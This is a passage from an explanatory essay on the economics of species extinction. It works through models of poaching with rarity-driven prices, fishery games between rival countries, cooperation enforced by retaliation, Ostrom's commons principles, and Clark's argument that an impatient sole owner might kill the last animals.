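Holden and McDonald-Madden apply their model to African elephants, using figures from earlier research on poaching. They start with 300,000 elephants in a range that could hold 500,000, with a maximum growth rate of 6% a year. A poaching expedition costs $2,000, and a gang receives $3,000 per elephant. With q at 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, an expedition kills between three and four elephants at the starting population, so each kill costs about $560.

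They compare a price that rises slowly with rarity (z = 0.5) with one that rises steeply (z = 1.5), both with no minimum price. The table adds a fixed price for comparison. All three rules give a price of $3,000 today.

| Elephants alive | Cost of killing one | Fixed price | z = 0.5 | z = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | $560 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 100,000 | $1,700 | $3,000 | $5,200 | $15,600 |
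| 50,000 | $3,300 | $3,000 | $7,300 | $44,100 |
| 10,000 | $16,700 | $3,000 | $16,400 | $493,000 |
| 1,000 | $167,000 | $3,000 | $52,000 | $15.6 million |
| **Elephants left in the end** | | **about 55,600** | **about 10,300** | **none** |

At a fixed price, the population settles at the usual c/(pq), or about 55,600 elephants. With z at 0.5, poaching comes in intense bursts while the population swings towards about 10,300, or 2% of what the range could hold. At that level, about 4,900 expeditions a year kill some 600 elephants, so most gangs come home with nothing. The elephants sell for about $16,200 each, just enough in total to cover the cost of all the expeditions.

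With z at 1.5, the price would equal the cost only at a population of about 8.7 million elephants. The range cannot hold that many, so killing an elephant is profitable at every possible population size and the species goes extinct. The percentage of elephants lost each year rises as the population shrinks. Holden and McDonald-Madden note that declining wildlife populations often follow this pattern.

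Both the preprint and the published article give b as 5.3 × 10⁵ for the slow price rise, which must be a misprint. That value would make today's price about $970 and leave nearly 99,000 elephants. A b of about 1.64 × 10⁶ gives both the $3,000 price and the 10,300 survivors. The article also gives two values of b for the steep rise, 4.7 × 10¹¹ in the text and 1.5 × 10¹¹ in a caption, while matching the $3,000 price requires about 4.9 × 10¹¹. All three values lead to extinction, so this discrepancy does not affect the result.

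The model makes a much stronger case that poachers would hunt elephants to near-extinction than that they would track down the very last one, because its price rule gives absurd values for the last few animals. With z at 1.5, a gang would receive $493 million per elephant when 100 were left and $493 billion for the last one. Holden and McDonald-Madden acknowledge that complete extinction in their model requires a price that rises without limit, because the search cost does too. If no buyer paid more than $1 million, poachers would stop at about 167 elephants. Even then, a population that small, scattered over a huge range, might well die out through bad luck or a natural Allee effect.

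The example also doesn't predict what will happen to elephants. Holden and McDonald-Madden lacked the data to estimate how ivory prices respond to elephant numbers, and they chose an arbitrary value for how quickly poachers react.

### Animals alive or animals sold

The main objection to this theory is that its model bases the price on how many animals are still alive. Buyers compete for the animals on sale, so the price should depend on how many reach the market. When hunters rush to kill a shrinking herd, the number alive can fall while the number on sale rises.

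Whether the price depends on the number alive or the number sold matters most for the overshoot that dooms large herds. Suppose 200 animals are left in the running example and hunters put in 300 days a year. They sell 60 animals, though the herd can sustain a harvest of only 16 a year. If the price depends on the number alive, it stays at 100 and a day's hunting brings in 20, just enough to cover its cost. If the price is instead 100 when 16 animals are sold and falls in inverse proportion to the number sold, 60 animals sell for about 27 each. A day then brings in about 5, and hunters have good reason to leave before the herd reaches 50.

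Holden and McDonald-Madden reply that they chose their rule to match the curves Courchamp and colleagues had drawn. They cite several studies in which rarer species have higher prices, but also evidence that prices fall when the market supply grows, as with captive parrots in Australia. Because the number alive and the number sold may rise and fall together, they say it may be hard to tell which rule fits best. They add that hunting can also cause extinction when price depends on the catch. Burgess and colleagues set the price at b/Y^z, where Y is the yearly catch, and found that extinction is possible when z is greater than β.

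This reply preserves the claim that rising prices can make it profitable to hunt a species to extinction, but only part of the claim about thresholds. When z and β are both 1, for example, the supply-based model leads either to extinction from every starting point or to a stable population, so no threshold determines the outcome. Holden and McDonald-Madden's finding that large herds are in danger also needs new support if a surge in hunting lowers the price.

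The two price rules fit different buyers. Someone who wants meat cares about how much is on sale, while a collector may care about how few animals exist and be keener to own one after hearing that the species is endangered. Midgette and Gore (2026), in *How illegal wildlife trade adheres to and defies conventional market behavior*, propose that scarcity can increase demand itself in some illegal markets, because owning something exclusive confers status. This is a hypothesis, and their evidence shows only correlation.

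The price in the model is what the hunter is paid, which may be a small fraction of the retail price. Scales that sold for $450–650 a kilogram in Vietnam and China earned a Nigerian poacher perhaps $5–10. If traders keep most of the rarity premium, a steep rise in the retail price may do little to cover the hunter's search costs.

### What depends on having many hunters

Courchamp and colleagues built their model for open access. In *Application of the Anthropogenic Allee Effect Model to Trophy Hunting* (2013), Harris, Cooney and Leader-Williams object that open access poorly describes most trophy-hunting programmes. They argue that the assumption obscures what state, communal or private rights over the animals could do.

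With 25 animals left in the running example, killing one brings in 1,360 and costs 800 however many other people are hunting, so this part of the argument would hold for a single hunter. But the comparison leaves out what the animal would be worth alive. Under open access, no hunter can count on collecting that value, so the omission matters little. A sole owner would include it, and would not send out more hunters just because the last trip made a profit. The spiral below 50 animals therefore depends on free entry.

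However, sole ownership does not remove the rarity premium. If an owner in the running example keeps about 610 animals and kills only the yearly growth, the profit is about 1,170 a year. Keeping 20 animals and killing two a year raises the profit to about 2,100, because each one sells for 2,080. An owner who could keep poachers out would therefore have a reason to make the species rare. Whether killing the last 20 would then be profitable depends on the owner's discount rate and on what buyers would pay for the final few.

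Buyers of a rare species can also compete with each other. In *Less is more*, Gault, Meinard and Courchamp (2008) model people who each choose between consuming the species now and waiting. Consuming it brings satisfaction, minus a penalty for competition that rises with the number of other consumers. Someone who waits gets that satisfaction only if the species has not run out, and faces at least as much competition. Consuming now is therefore better whatever the others do.

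Gault and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, but it automatically meets only half of the definition. The other half requires that buyers be better off if they all waited than if they all consumed now, which depends on how much they lose by competing. The model also gives no reward for waiting, whereas the herd in the two-hunter example grew by 20% in a year. If waiting let the species recover and made it cheaper to buy, a patient buyer might prefer to wait, though one who valued it only for its rarity would not.

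## The case that rivalry between hunters defeats restraint

The two hunters in the first example faced each other once, over a single herd. Hunters who share a hunting ground usually meet every season, and each season's kill affects how many animals they find in the next. A hunter who spares an animal therefore has to consider that a rival may kill its young. But a hunter who has been cheated can also retaliate a year later, which was impossible in the one-shot game.

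### The Great Fish War

Levhari and Mirman built the standard model of this rivalry in *The Great Fish War* (1980), with international disputes over fishing rights in mind. In the model, several countries fish the same stock. Each sets its catch based only on how many fish there are, not on what the others did before, so no country threatens or punishes another.

The stock, x, is measured as a fraction of its unfished size. If the countries leave a stock of L after the season, next year's stock is L^γ, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.5, leaving 25% produces a stock of 50% next year. A country that catches c gets a benefit of ln c, so doubling a small catch is worth as much as doubling a large one. Each country multiplies next year's benefit by a discount factor β = 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the discount rate. (This β is unrelated to the one that described search costs.) A β of 0.9 means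 a discount rate of about 11%.

To choose its catch, a country needs to know what the fish it leaves are worth. If it always takes the same share of the stock, 1% more fish today means a catch about 1% larger this year, γ% larger next year, γ²% larger the year after, and so on. Discounted and added up, these gains come to

A = 1 + γβ + (γβ)² + … = 1/(1 − γβ).

Catching c and leaving L therefore gives the country ln c now and γβA ln L in the future, plus a constant. One more fish caught adds 1/c to the first term and takes γβA/L from the second. The best catch makes the two equal:

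c = L(1 − γβ)/(γβ).

With γ at 0.5 and β at 0.9, γβ is 0.45, and the country catches 1.22 fish for every fish it leaves in the sea. A sole owner therefore catches 55% of the stock and leaves γβ, or 45%. N countries that cooperate leave the same 45% and split the catch. But if they compete, each of them catches 1.22 fish for every one left. Total catch plus survivors must add up to the stock, Nc + L = x, so the share left alive is

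L/x = γβ/(N − (N − 1)γβ).

This is 29% with two rivals and 8% with ten. *Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand* (Masoudi and Santugini, 2014) derives the same result for two countries. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) gives an equilibrium condition for any number of countries, which reduces to this formula when they all catch the same amount.

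The table applies the formula to hunters sharing a habitat with room for 1,000 animals, once the herd has settled at a steady size.

| | Share left alive | Herd before the season | Total yearly kill | Kill per hunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hunters cooperate | 45% | 450 | 248 | 124 |
| Two hunters compete | 29% | 290 | 206 | 103 |
| Ten hunters cooperate | 45% | 450 | 248 | 25 |
| Ten hunters compete | 8% | 76 | 70 | 7 |

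Ten rivals each end up with less than a third of what they could have had. No single hunter can fix this by holding back, because the other nine would share most of the benefit.

Expected growth in demand can make the rivalry worse. In Masoudi and Santugini's model, each country's demand for fish grows at its own rate. A country that expects its own demand to grow catches less today, to save fish for later. Its rival catches more, because it expects fewer fish to be left once the other country's demand has grown. If the two cooperated, both would catch less.

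### What it takes to reach zero

In the Great Fish War the stock shrinks but never reaches zero, for two reasons. First, under the growth formula, ten competing hunters leave about six animals alive after each season, and these become 76 by the next season, which is faster than any whale or rhinoceros can breed. Second, the logarithm makes a catch of zero infinitely bad, so no country ever takes the last fish. Masoudi and Santugini also allow γ to equal 1, which means that the stock does not grow at all. Even then, ten rivals with a β of 0.9 leave 47% of it each year, so it approaches zero without reaching it.

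A minimum viable population is enough to change this. Suppose the herd of 1,000 dies out if fewer than 50 animals survive a season. Two rivals leave 84, but three leave 46. (This assumes that they don't notice the threshold. Hunters who knew about it might hold back just enough to stay above it.)

*Harvesting the Commons* (Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger, 2016) drops both assumptions that protect the fish. In its model, a small population grows at a finite rate r, and a catch of zero is merely worth nothing. Each harvester is too small to affect the stock, so each takes whatever amount is worth the effort of harvesting. The stock survives if the total catch stays below the most it can replace in a year, which is rK/4 for logistic growth with carrying capacity K.

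A herd with a maximum growth rate of 10%, in a habitat with room for 1,000 animals, can add at most 25 animals a year. If each hunter wants one animal a year, 20 hunters can hunt a full herd without endangering it or reducing each other's catch. With 30 hunters, the kill exceeds growth at every herd size, and the herd disappears in finite time. A herd of 20 adds only about two animals a year, so three hunters taking one each are enough to wipe it out. In this model, killing an animal doesn't cost more as the herd shrinks, so the hunters have no incentive to stop.

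Dasgupta and colleagues assume throughout that r is greater than the discount rate, so a sole owner would keep the herd. They conclude that impatience should not be the explanation when such a resource collapses. The outcome depends on how many people harvest the resource, how much harvesting costs them and how productive the resource is. A drought or a better weapon can therefore ruin a commons that had survived for centuries without any rules.

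### Crowds that follow the fish

The same thing can happen when hunters choose where to go as well as how much to take. *Mean-field games for harvesting problems* (Kobeissi, Mazari-Fouquer and Ruiz-Balet, 2024) models fishing as a *mean-field game*, a game with so many players that each responds to the crowd as a whole and ignores their own effect on it. Each fisherman moves around to maximize their catch minus the cost of moving.

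In the simplest version of Kobeissi and colleagues' model, the water forms a ring that is richest at one point. If the average death rate from fishing is below the average growth rate of an uncrowded fish population, fish survive in exactly one equilibrium. Above that threshold, every equilibrium has no fish left, and every fisherman earns nothing. Even then, they point out, it is easy to construct plans under which the fish survive and every fisherman earns something. For example, crowding the boats into one stretch of water can leave a refuge from which fish spread. But each fisherman would gain by leaving the crowd for the refuge, so the plan is not an equilibrium.

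This model has no Allee effect. The same three mathematicians had included one a year earlier in *The tragedy of the commons* (2023), which shares its main title with Hardin's essay. In that model, a fish population that would spread into empty water if left alone can retreat until it is extinct when every fisherman follows their own best strategy. In at least some cases, coordination would save the fish and pay each fisherman more. The mathematicians proved that such a retreat can exist, but not that a real population would settle into it from ordinary starting conditions.

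These models fit a large fleet much better than a few hunters around a last herd. In *Uniqueness and attractiveness of stationary solutions in a harvesting mean field game*, Lamonaca, Mazari-Fouquer and Nadin (2026) extend the 2024 model but concede that its central assumption may be unrealistic, since one fisherman with modern equipment can affect whether a population survives. They also assume that resources exceed the total mass of fishermen, which guarantees that fish can survive, so their results are of little use for understanding extinction.

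A shared resource can survive an increase in rivals. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models one "responsible" population, which restores a shared resource, alongside any number of greedy ones that only consume it. The leader of each greedy population chooses how hard to exploit the resource. As the number of greedy populations grows, each one takes less, and their total take approaches a ceiling.

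The amount of the resource left at that ceiling depends on the responsible population. If its members do better by consuming little when the resource is nearly gone, even when everyone around them already does, the resource settles at a positive level no matter how many greedy populations there are. In Vahmian and Paarporn's numerical examples, this level is 28% of full abundance when the incentive to consume little is strong and 9% when it is weaker. Without the incentive, the resource declines to zero.

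This result is less reassuring than it looks because it covers only choices that do not destroy the resource. Without that restriction, there are infinitely many equilibria in which the resource is gone. If the others already take more than the responsible population can restore, a greedy leader cannot save the resource even by taking nothing, and so has no reason to cut back.

### When retaliation can protect the herd

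Hunters in all these models ignore the past. If they can remember who overhunted, restraint may become an equilibrium. Each hunter holds back as long as everyone else does, and if anyone cheats, they all return to hunting without limit. In *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, Cave (1987) added such threats to the Great Fish War and found that they can make all the players better off, although repeated or severe cheating limits how much cooperation is possible. Cave also asked whether the threats would hold if players could renegotiate. After somebody cheats, everyone may gain by forgiving and starting again, and the threats are less likely to deter a hunter who expects forgiveness.

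Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, worked out how many parties such a threat can hold together. (A supergame is a game repeated without a fixed end.) Suppose N identical hunters earn a total of π₀ a year by cooperating and π* a year after an agreement collapses. A hunter who cheats gets an extra π_d once, by hunting the herd down to the point where another kill no longer pays. The others notice after a year, and from then on the cheat loses (π₀ − π*)/N every year. Cheating does not pay if

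N < β(π₀ − π*)/((1 − β)π_d).

A hunter who kills one of the last animals while others hold back keeps all of the one-off gain but bears only a share of the later loss, and that share shrinks as the group grows.

One of Hannesson's cases has a maximum growth rate of 20% and a β of 0.9. If the case is scaled to a habitat with room for 1,000 animals and a price of 100 per animal, killing one animal costs 10 when the habitat is full and 100 when 100 animals are left. Hunters who cooperate kill 45 animals each season, leave 347 alive and together earn about 3,300. A hunter who cheats earns about 12,300 extra by reducing the herd to 100, which is nearly four times the whole group's annual profit. After that, unrestrained hunting earns the group only about 145 a year.

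With two hunters, if either cheats, each loses about 1,580 a year from the next season on, a loss worth 14,200 today. That is more than a hunter gains by cheating, so the agreement holds. With three hunters, each one's loss is worth only about 9,500 today, which is less than the gain, so the agreement fails. Up to three hunters can cooperate at a discount rate of 5%, and up to 15 at 1%.

Punishment also has to last a long time. In the two-hunter case, a threat to hunt without limit for a fixed period and then return to the agreement works only if the period is at least 19 years, not counting the time the herd would need to recover. Such a threat may not deter a government that faces an election in four years or a hunter who plans to retire in ten.

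Hannesson found that raising the minimum cost of a kill from 10% to 90% of the price roughly doubles the number of parties that can cooperate, because a cheat has to stop sooner and gains less. Rising search costs therefore make agreements easier to keep, in addition to ending hunts. Animals that stay easy to find lack both protections.

Hunters find it harder to cooperate when their costs differ. A hunter with cheaper boats or better trackers can keep hunting after the others have to stop, and so suffers less when an agreement collapses. Hannesson found that a modest advantage for one party can cut the number of parties able to cooperate to little more than two.

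Territories help hunters cooperate. If each hunter controls one area and the animals stay put during the season but breed as one population, a cheat can strip only that area. In the case above, any number of hunters could then cooperate at a β of 0.9, but at most seven at 0.85 and four at 0.8. Quick detection helps even more. If the others discovered the cheating and responded in the same season, no hunter would ever gain by cheating, however many hunters there were.

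Outsiders do a lot of damage even if they can reach only a small share of the animals. Hannesson considers a country that controls 95% of a fish stock while anyone may fish the other 5% on the high seas. The country does best by leaving 75% as many fish as it would if it controlled the whole stock, and the total value of the fishery falls by a third. The country still gets most of the benefit of leaving fish uncaught, but outsiders take enough of it that leaving as many is no longer worthwhile.

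### Why the threat weakens near the end

Scarcity alone does not make retaliation less effective. In the Great Fish War, with the numbers used above, the threat of returning to unrestrained fishing supports full cooperation between two countries, or even ten, at any stock size, because having fewer fish reduces the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment in the same proportion. This result depends on the model's assumption that the stock grows very fast when it is small.

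A simpler case makes it easier to see what changes near the end. Suppose a herd is worth V after expenses and grows by a share g each year. N hunters agree to kill only the growth, so each earns gV/N a year. A hunter who cheats takes the whole herd at once and gets V on top of this year's share. The income the cheat gives up is worth gV/(Nδ), so restraint is an equilibrium only if

N ≤ g/δ.

With one hunter, this is the sole owner's rule. With 20% growth and a 5% discount rate, up to four hunters can restrain themselves. At the 10% discount rate from the first example, the limit is two.

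This condition does not depend on the size of the herd, but a small herd usually has worse values of g and δ. If the survivors struggle to find mates and growth falls to 8%, even two hunters with a discount rate of 5% cannot keep an agreement. Below the minimum viable population, g is negative, so a hunter who breaks the agreement loses no future hunting.

A small herd may also vanish even if every hunter keeps the agreement, because disease kills it or a stranger finds it. If the yearly chance of this is h, the limit on N becomes g(1 − h)/(δ + h). With growth of 20%, a discount rate of 5% and a 5% yearly risk, the limit falls from 4 to 1.9, so two hunters can no longer trust each other, although a single owner would still wait. A rarity premium weakens the threat further, because each animal sells for less as the herd recovers.

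The threat also fails if everyone knows when hunting will end. In the last season before a ban, for instance, nobody can lose future hunting by cheating, so everyone cheats. Hunters who expect this have no reason to hold back in the season before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season. An agreement can therefore work only if there is a real chance, in every season, that another will follow.

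### Ostrom's reply to Hardin

Hardin saw private ownership and state control as the two ways out of the tragedy. Ostrom replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that the users themselves often find a third. She objected that herders and fishers who live side by side can often change the rules of their game, unlike the prisoners in the dilemma. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for instance, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter, and anyone could check compliance by counting cows.

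Ostrom compared commons that had lasted for generations with others that had failed, and found eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet. The resource has clear boundaries and clear rules about who may use it. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more. Most users can take part in changing the rules. The people who watch for cheating are users themselves or answer to them. Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences. Users have an easy way to settle disputes. The government lets them make their own rules. Where the resource is part of a larger system, local groups work within larger ones.

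Several of these conditions correspond to terms in Hannesson's calculation. Clear boundaries keep strangers out and N small. When neighbours watch each other, a cheat has less time before the others respond. Small penalties let the group punish one offender without returning to unlimited hunting, which would also hurt the innocent. Disputes that are easy to settle are less likely to destroy the agreement.

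These arrangements can decay. Dasgupta and colleagues cite research on South Asian commons where local institutions have eroded so far that the land now resembles open access. The conditions are also hardest to meet for the animals that matter most here. A village that can count its cows has much less chance of watching a herd that crosses borders, or of keeping out a stranger for whom one animal is worth several years' wages.

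### Two experiments with a point of collapse

Experiments can show how people behave when they know exactly where a shared resource collapses. In *Cooperating with the Future*, Hauser, Rand, Peysakhovich and Nowak (2014) gave online groups of five people a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, later groups got nothing. Taking 20 was the best choice for anyone who cared only about their own payment, since the refilled pool went to strangers.

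When people decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool, mainly because a minority took far more than their share. When each group voted and everyone received the median amount, the pool consistently survived. Voting let the majority restrain the greedy and reassured people who would hold back only if others did. It worked only if the result bound everyone, which suggests that agreements are less likely to work when some hunters can ignore them. The money at stake was also tiny compared with the price of a rare animal.

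In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) had players bear the risk of loss themselves. Six students started with €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability that the experimenters announced at the start. Holding money back from the fund is much like killing an animal too soon, although the game involves contributing rather than hunting.

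At a 90% risk of loss, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50% one of ten did, and at 10% none did. Failing was quite sensible at 10%, because a student who contributed nothing could expect to keep €36, while one who paid a fair share of a successful fund kept €20. At 90%, a student who contributed nothing could expect to keep only €4 if the group failed, yet half of the groups still failed.

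### A dilemma or a problem of trust

At 90%, the students face a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because the game has two equilibria. If the other five students will each pay €20, the sixth does better to pay as well, because a student who holds back will probably lose everything. If the others will pay nothing, the sixth should pay nothing too. The groups that failed had ended up in the worse equilibrium.

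Repeated hunting can have the same structure. Suppose two hunters with a discount rate of 5% hunt the same herd, which is worth 100 after expenses and grows by 20% a year. Each can kill only the growth for as long as the other does the same, or kill the whole herd this season. The table lists hunter A's payoff first, and both payoffs include all future income.

| | B holds back | B kills everything |
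|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 210, 210 | 10, 110 |
| **A kills everything** | 110, 10 | 60, 60 |

Killing is no longer A's best choice regardless of what B does. If B holds back, A gets 210 by holding back too and only 110 by killing. If B kills, A does better to kill as well. A should hold back if the chance that B will do so is at least one in three. Promises to hold back can help even if no court enforces them, because a hunter who believes the other's promise has no reason to break their own. But a rumour that B is about to cheat can lead to the loss of a herd that both hunters wanted to keep.

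The prisoner's dilemma is the better model when hunters don't expect to meet again or can't tell who cheated. It also applies if the future becomes less certain. With a 5% chance each year that a stranger takes the herd, joint restraint is worth 105 to each hunter instead of 210. Killing alone is still worth 110, so killing is again the best choice whatever the other hunter does.

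## The case that an impatient owner would also kill the last animals

Giving the whole herd to one hunter would end the rivalry, and economists once thought it would also protect the animals. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, recount that Crutchfield and Zellner reached this conclusion in a 1962 study of the Pacific halibut fishery. According to the study, a private owner would never cut a stock below the size that gives the largest yearly catch, however high the owner's discount rate.

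Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, disagreed. In two 1973 papers, *The Economics of Overexploitation* in *Science* and *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species* in the *Journal of Political Economy*, he argued that an owner with no rivals may earn the most by killing every animal. Clark wrote that economists had studied competition so closely that they had overlooked an owner who "might actually prefer extermination to conservation" (quoted in the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish*, 2007).

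### A herd as an investment

An owner can keep a herd, which grows by breeding, or sell the animals and invest the money elsewhere to earn interest. The owner therefore has to compare how much one more living animal would add to the herd's yearly growth with the discount rate δ.

Suppose first that killing an animal costs almost nothing, so each one brings in its full price p. With logistic growth, one more animal in a herd of x adds

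r(1 − 2x/K)

animals a year. This is less than the herd's average growth rate, because the extra animal also eats food that the others would have eaten. In the running example, with r at 10% and room for 1,000 animals, one more animal in a herd of 250 adds 0.05 animals a year, a yield of 5%. An owner with a discount rate of 5% would keep exactly 250. In general, the owner keeps

x* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r).

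If δ is greater than r, the formula gives a negative number, and the owner sells every animal. Even the last few, which have the highest percentage growth, multiply too slowly to be worth keeping.

The price does not appear in the formula because a higher price raises both the value of the young and what the owner could get by selling the parents today.

This puts slow breeders at a disadvantage, since they compete with every other use of the owner's money. In *The economics of species extinction*, Fraser, Roberts and Brock report that the economist Timothy Swanson concluded that species die out because people see them as "an inferior asset". Swanson extended Clark's model to land animals such as elephants, whose owners may want the land for something else. If cattle could earn 3 a year on the land that each wild animal needs, the best yield in the example would drop from 10% to 7%, and an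 owner with a discount rate of 8% would kill the whole herd.

### Clark's rule with search costs

Most animals become harder to find as their numbers fall, which gives the owner a second reason to keep them. Let c(x) be the cost of killing one animal when x are alive, and F(x) the herd's yearly growth, which is also the number the owner can kill each year without shrinking it. Sparing one more animal means giving up a profit of p − c(x) today. In return, the herd grows by F′(x) more animals a year, and every animal in the yearly kill becomes slightly cheaper to find. The owner stops reducing the herd where these two benefits add up to the discount rate:

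F′(x) − c′(x)F(x)/(p − c(x)) = δ.

(A prime marks the change from adding one animal. c′(x) is negative, so the second term adds to the yield.) *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks* (Clark, Clarke and Munro, 1979) calls this the "modified golden rule", after a similar rule for investment in a whole economy.

In the running example, an animal sells for 100 and costs 20,000/x to kill, where x is the number alive. With 400 animals alive, a kill costs 50 and makes a profit of 50. Sparing one more animal means giving up that profit, but it adds 0.02 animals a year, a yield of 2%. It also lowers the cost of each kill by about 0.125, which saves 3 a year on a yearly kill of 24, or another 6% of the 50 given up. The total yield is 8%, so an owner with a discount rate of 8% keeps 400 animals, compared with only 100 if killing them cost nothing.

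In this model, the cost of a kill rises without limit as the animals become rarer, so no discount rate leads to extinction. Clark's result holds only if the last animals sell for more than they cost to kill. Suppose instead that a kill costs 20,000/(x + 250), where x is the number of animals left. The cost then rises from 16 in a full habitat to about 80 for the last animal, which is still below the price of 100.

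| Owner's discount rate | Animals kept if killing costs nothing | If the last animal costs 80 to kill | If the cost rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 551 | 600 |
| 5% | 250 | 346 | 459 |
| 8% | 100 | 231 | 400 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 290 |
| Only this season counts | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The 200 in the last row is the number that open-access hunters would leave. Munro and Sumaila credit the economist Anthony Scott with recognizing in 1955 that an owner who cares only about the current season behaves the same way as competing users.

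Clark gave two conditions that together guarantee extinction. The price has to exceed the cost of killing the last animal, and δ has to be more than twice r. The factor of two arises because sparing an animal has two benefits, extra growth and cheaper hunting. Extra growth yields at most r. Under the first condition, if search costs fall more and more slowly as the herd grows, 1% more animals raises the profit per kill by less than 1%. Since the yearly kill is at most r times the herd, cheaper hunting also yields less than r. The two benefits together therefore yield less than 2r, which is below δ.

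Extinction can be profitable at lower discount rates too. When search costs are negligible, any discount rate δ above the growth rate r is enough. In the table's middle case, the yield peaks at about 12.2%, so every owner with a higher discount rate kills the whole herd.

Clark used the blue whale as his example. Struben rebuilds that example in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources* with a maximum growth rate of about 10% a year, which puts Clark's threshold at a discount rate of 20%. If the whale population could grow by only 5% a year, the threshold would be 10%. Neither threshold applies unless whalers could still sell the last blue whales for more than it cost to find them.

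An owner may leave fewer animals if the hunting equipment is already paid for. Clark and colleagues point out that boats may be useless for anything else, and then their cost no longer affects how many fish it pays to leave. Suppose half of the 20 that a day's hunting costs in the running example is for boats. At a discount rate of 5%, an owner who plans to replace the boats keeps 459 animals. An owner who is stuck with them counts only the other 10 and hunts the herd down to 368, if the fleet is big enough. In most cases the herd can recover as the boats wear out.

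### When the starting number matters

In the running example, the number of animals an owner inherits doesn't affect the number the owner finally keeps. An owner who inherits too many kills the surplus as fast as possible, and one who inherits too few stops hunting until the population recovers. This depends on a fixed price, which lets the owner sell any number of animals at once without lowering what each one sells for.

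Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979), in *The optimal extinction of a renewable natural resource*, dropped that assumption, so that each extra animal killed in a year adds less benefit than the one before. They found that a discount rate above the species' growth rate still makes extinction the best choice, but only if the owner starts with few animals. An impatient owner may keep a large herd because it is cheap to hunt, but won't wait years for a small herd to grow enough to offer the same advantage.

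The danger is greater for a species with a minimum viable population. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, proved that an owner whose herd starts close enough to that minimum profits most by driving it to extinction, whatever the discount rate. The proof requires only that some animals can still be killed at a profit once the herd is below the minimum. It holds even if the cost of a kill rises without limit as the last animals disappear. Lewis and Schmalensee had stated the result for some growth formulas in 1977, but Cropper found a mistake in their proof.

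An impatient owner would also kill the last animals because such a herd recovers so slowly. In the earlier case, the herd needs 150 animals to survive, and at a price of 200, hunting is profitable until 100 are left. Under Taylor and Weder's growth formula, a herd of 151 adds less than a tenth of an animal in its first year. Without hunting, it takes 52 years to reach 300 animals and about 61 to reach 700, the size that would bring in the most money, about 13,200 a year.

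At a discount rate of 10%, that distant income is worth only about 400 today, while killing 51 animals now earns about 1,960 and dooms the rest. At 5%, the same income is worth more than 13,000, and the owner waits. A herd even closer to 150 would take longer to grow. In the mathematics, however patient the owner is, some starting size is close enough to 150 that killing now earns more than waiting is worth. But real animals come in whole numbers, so the closest a herd can be is 151, and a very patient owner might still keep it.

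Cropper notes that open-access hunting may be why a herd is so close to its minimum. An owner who would have kept a thriving herd may then have good reason to kill the animals that remain.

### The dispute over costs

Clark stated that the last animals have to be profitable to hunt. A 1977 article by the economist Vernon Smith did not mention this condition and suggested that slow growth can be enough to make extinction the best plan. In *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, Sinn (1982) traced this result to Smith's assumption that doubling both the number of fishermen and the number of fish doubles the catch, while each extra fisherman catches less than the one before. Under this assumption, a small enough crew can make money from any stock, however small.

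Sinn objected that if the numbers of fish and fishermen both double, the catch should more than double, because the ocean stays the same size and the fish are easier to catch. He also saw little reason for one fisherman to catch less when another arrives, as long as the number of fish is the same. If each fisherman's catch depends only on the number of fish, and falls to zero as they disappear, the cost of catching a fish rises without limit, so the owner always leaves some alive. Sinn accepted that Clark's result applies to herding animals such as the Peruvian anchovy, where catches may stay high to the end. He also thought a minimum viable population might be the more realistic route to extinction.

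Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007) made a broader challenge in *Economics of Overexploitation Revisited*. They estimated the most profitable stock size for four fisheries: two Pacific tunas, Australia's northern tiger prawn, and its orange roughy, a slow-growing and long-lived fish. In all four, the most profitable stock was larger than the one that gives the biggest sustainable catch. Once the fish had recovered to that level, boats would need 20 to 30% less effort to bring in the same or a slightly smaller catch. The University of Washington, where Hilborn worked, announced that it would never be profitable to fish a stock to extinction. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn were more careful in the paper's summary. They accepted that maximizing profit could deplete a stock in theory, and limited their finding to many fisheries "at reasonable discount rates and at current prices and costs".

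Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, replied that the fear of extinction under private ownership was "regrettably, not baseless". In a comment with the same title, Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton answered that nobody can presume this outcome. They argued that even if the fish grow very slowly and the discount rate is much higher than their growth rate, the most profitable stock may still be larger than the stock that gives the largest sustainable catch.

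In the running example, a herd of 500 gives the largest sustainable kill, and the owner keeps more than that only at discount rates below about 3.3%. But if a day's hunting cost 40 instead of 20, hunting would break even at 400 animals, and the owner would keep more than 500 at any discount rate below 20%, twice the herd's growth rate. Grafton, Kompas and colleagues (*Maximum economic yield*, 2010) worked out when this happens under a more general catch formula, including cases where the discount rate exceeds the growth rate.

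A higher price leads the owner to keep fewer animals. At a discount rate of 12%, the owner in the running example keeps 346 animals when each sells for 100, but only 73 when each sells for 1,000. A finding that the owner would spare the last animals at current prices is therefore weak reassurance if the price could rise tenfold.

The two sides also disagreed about how catches depend on effort. Both can use the formula

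h = qE^α x^β,

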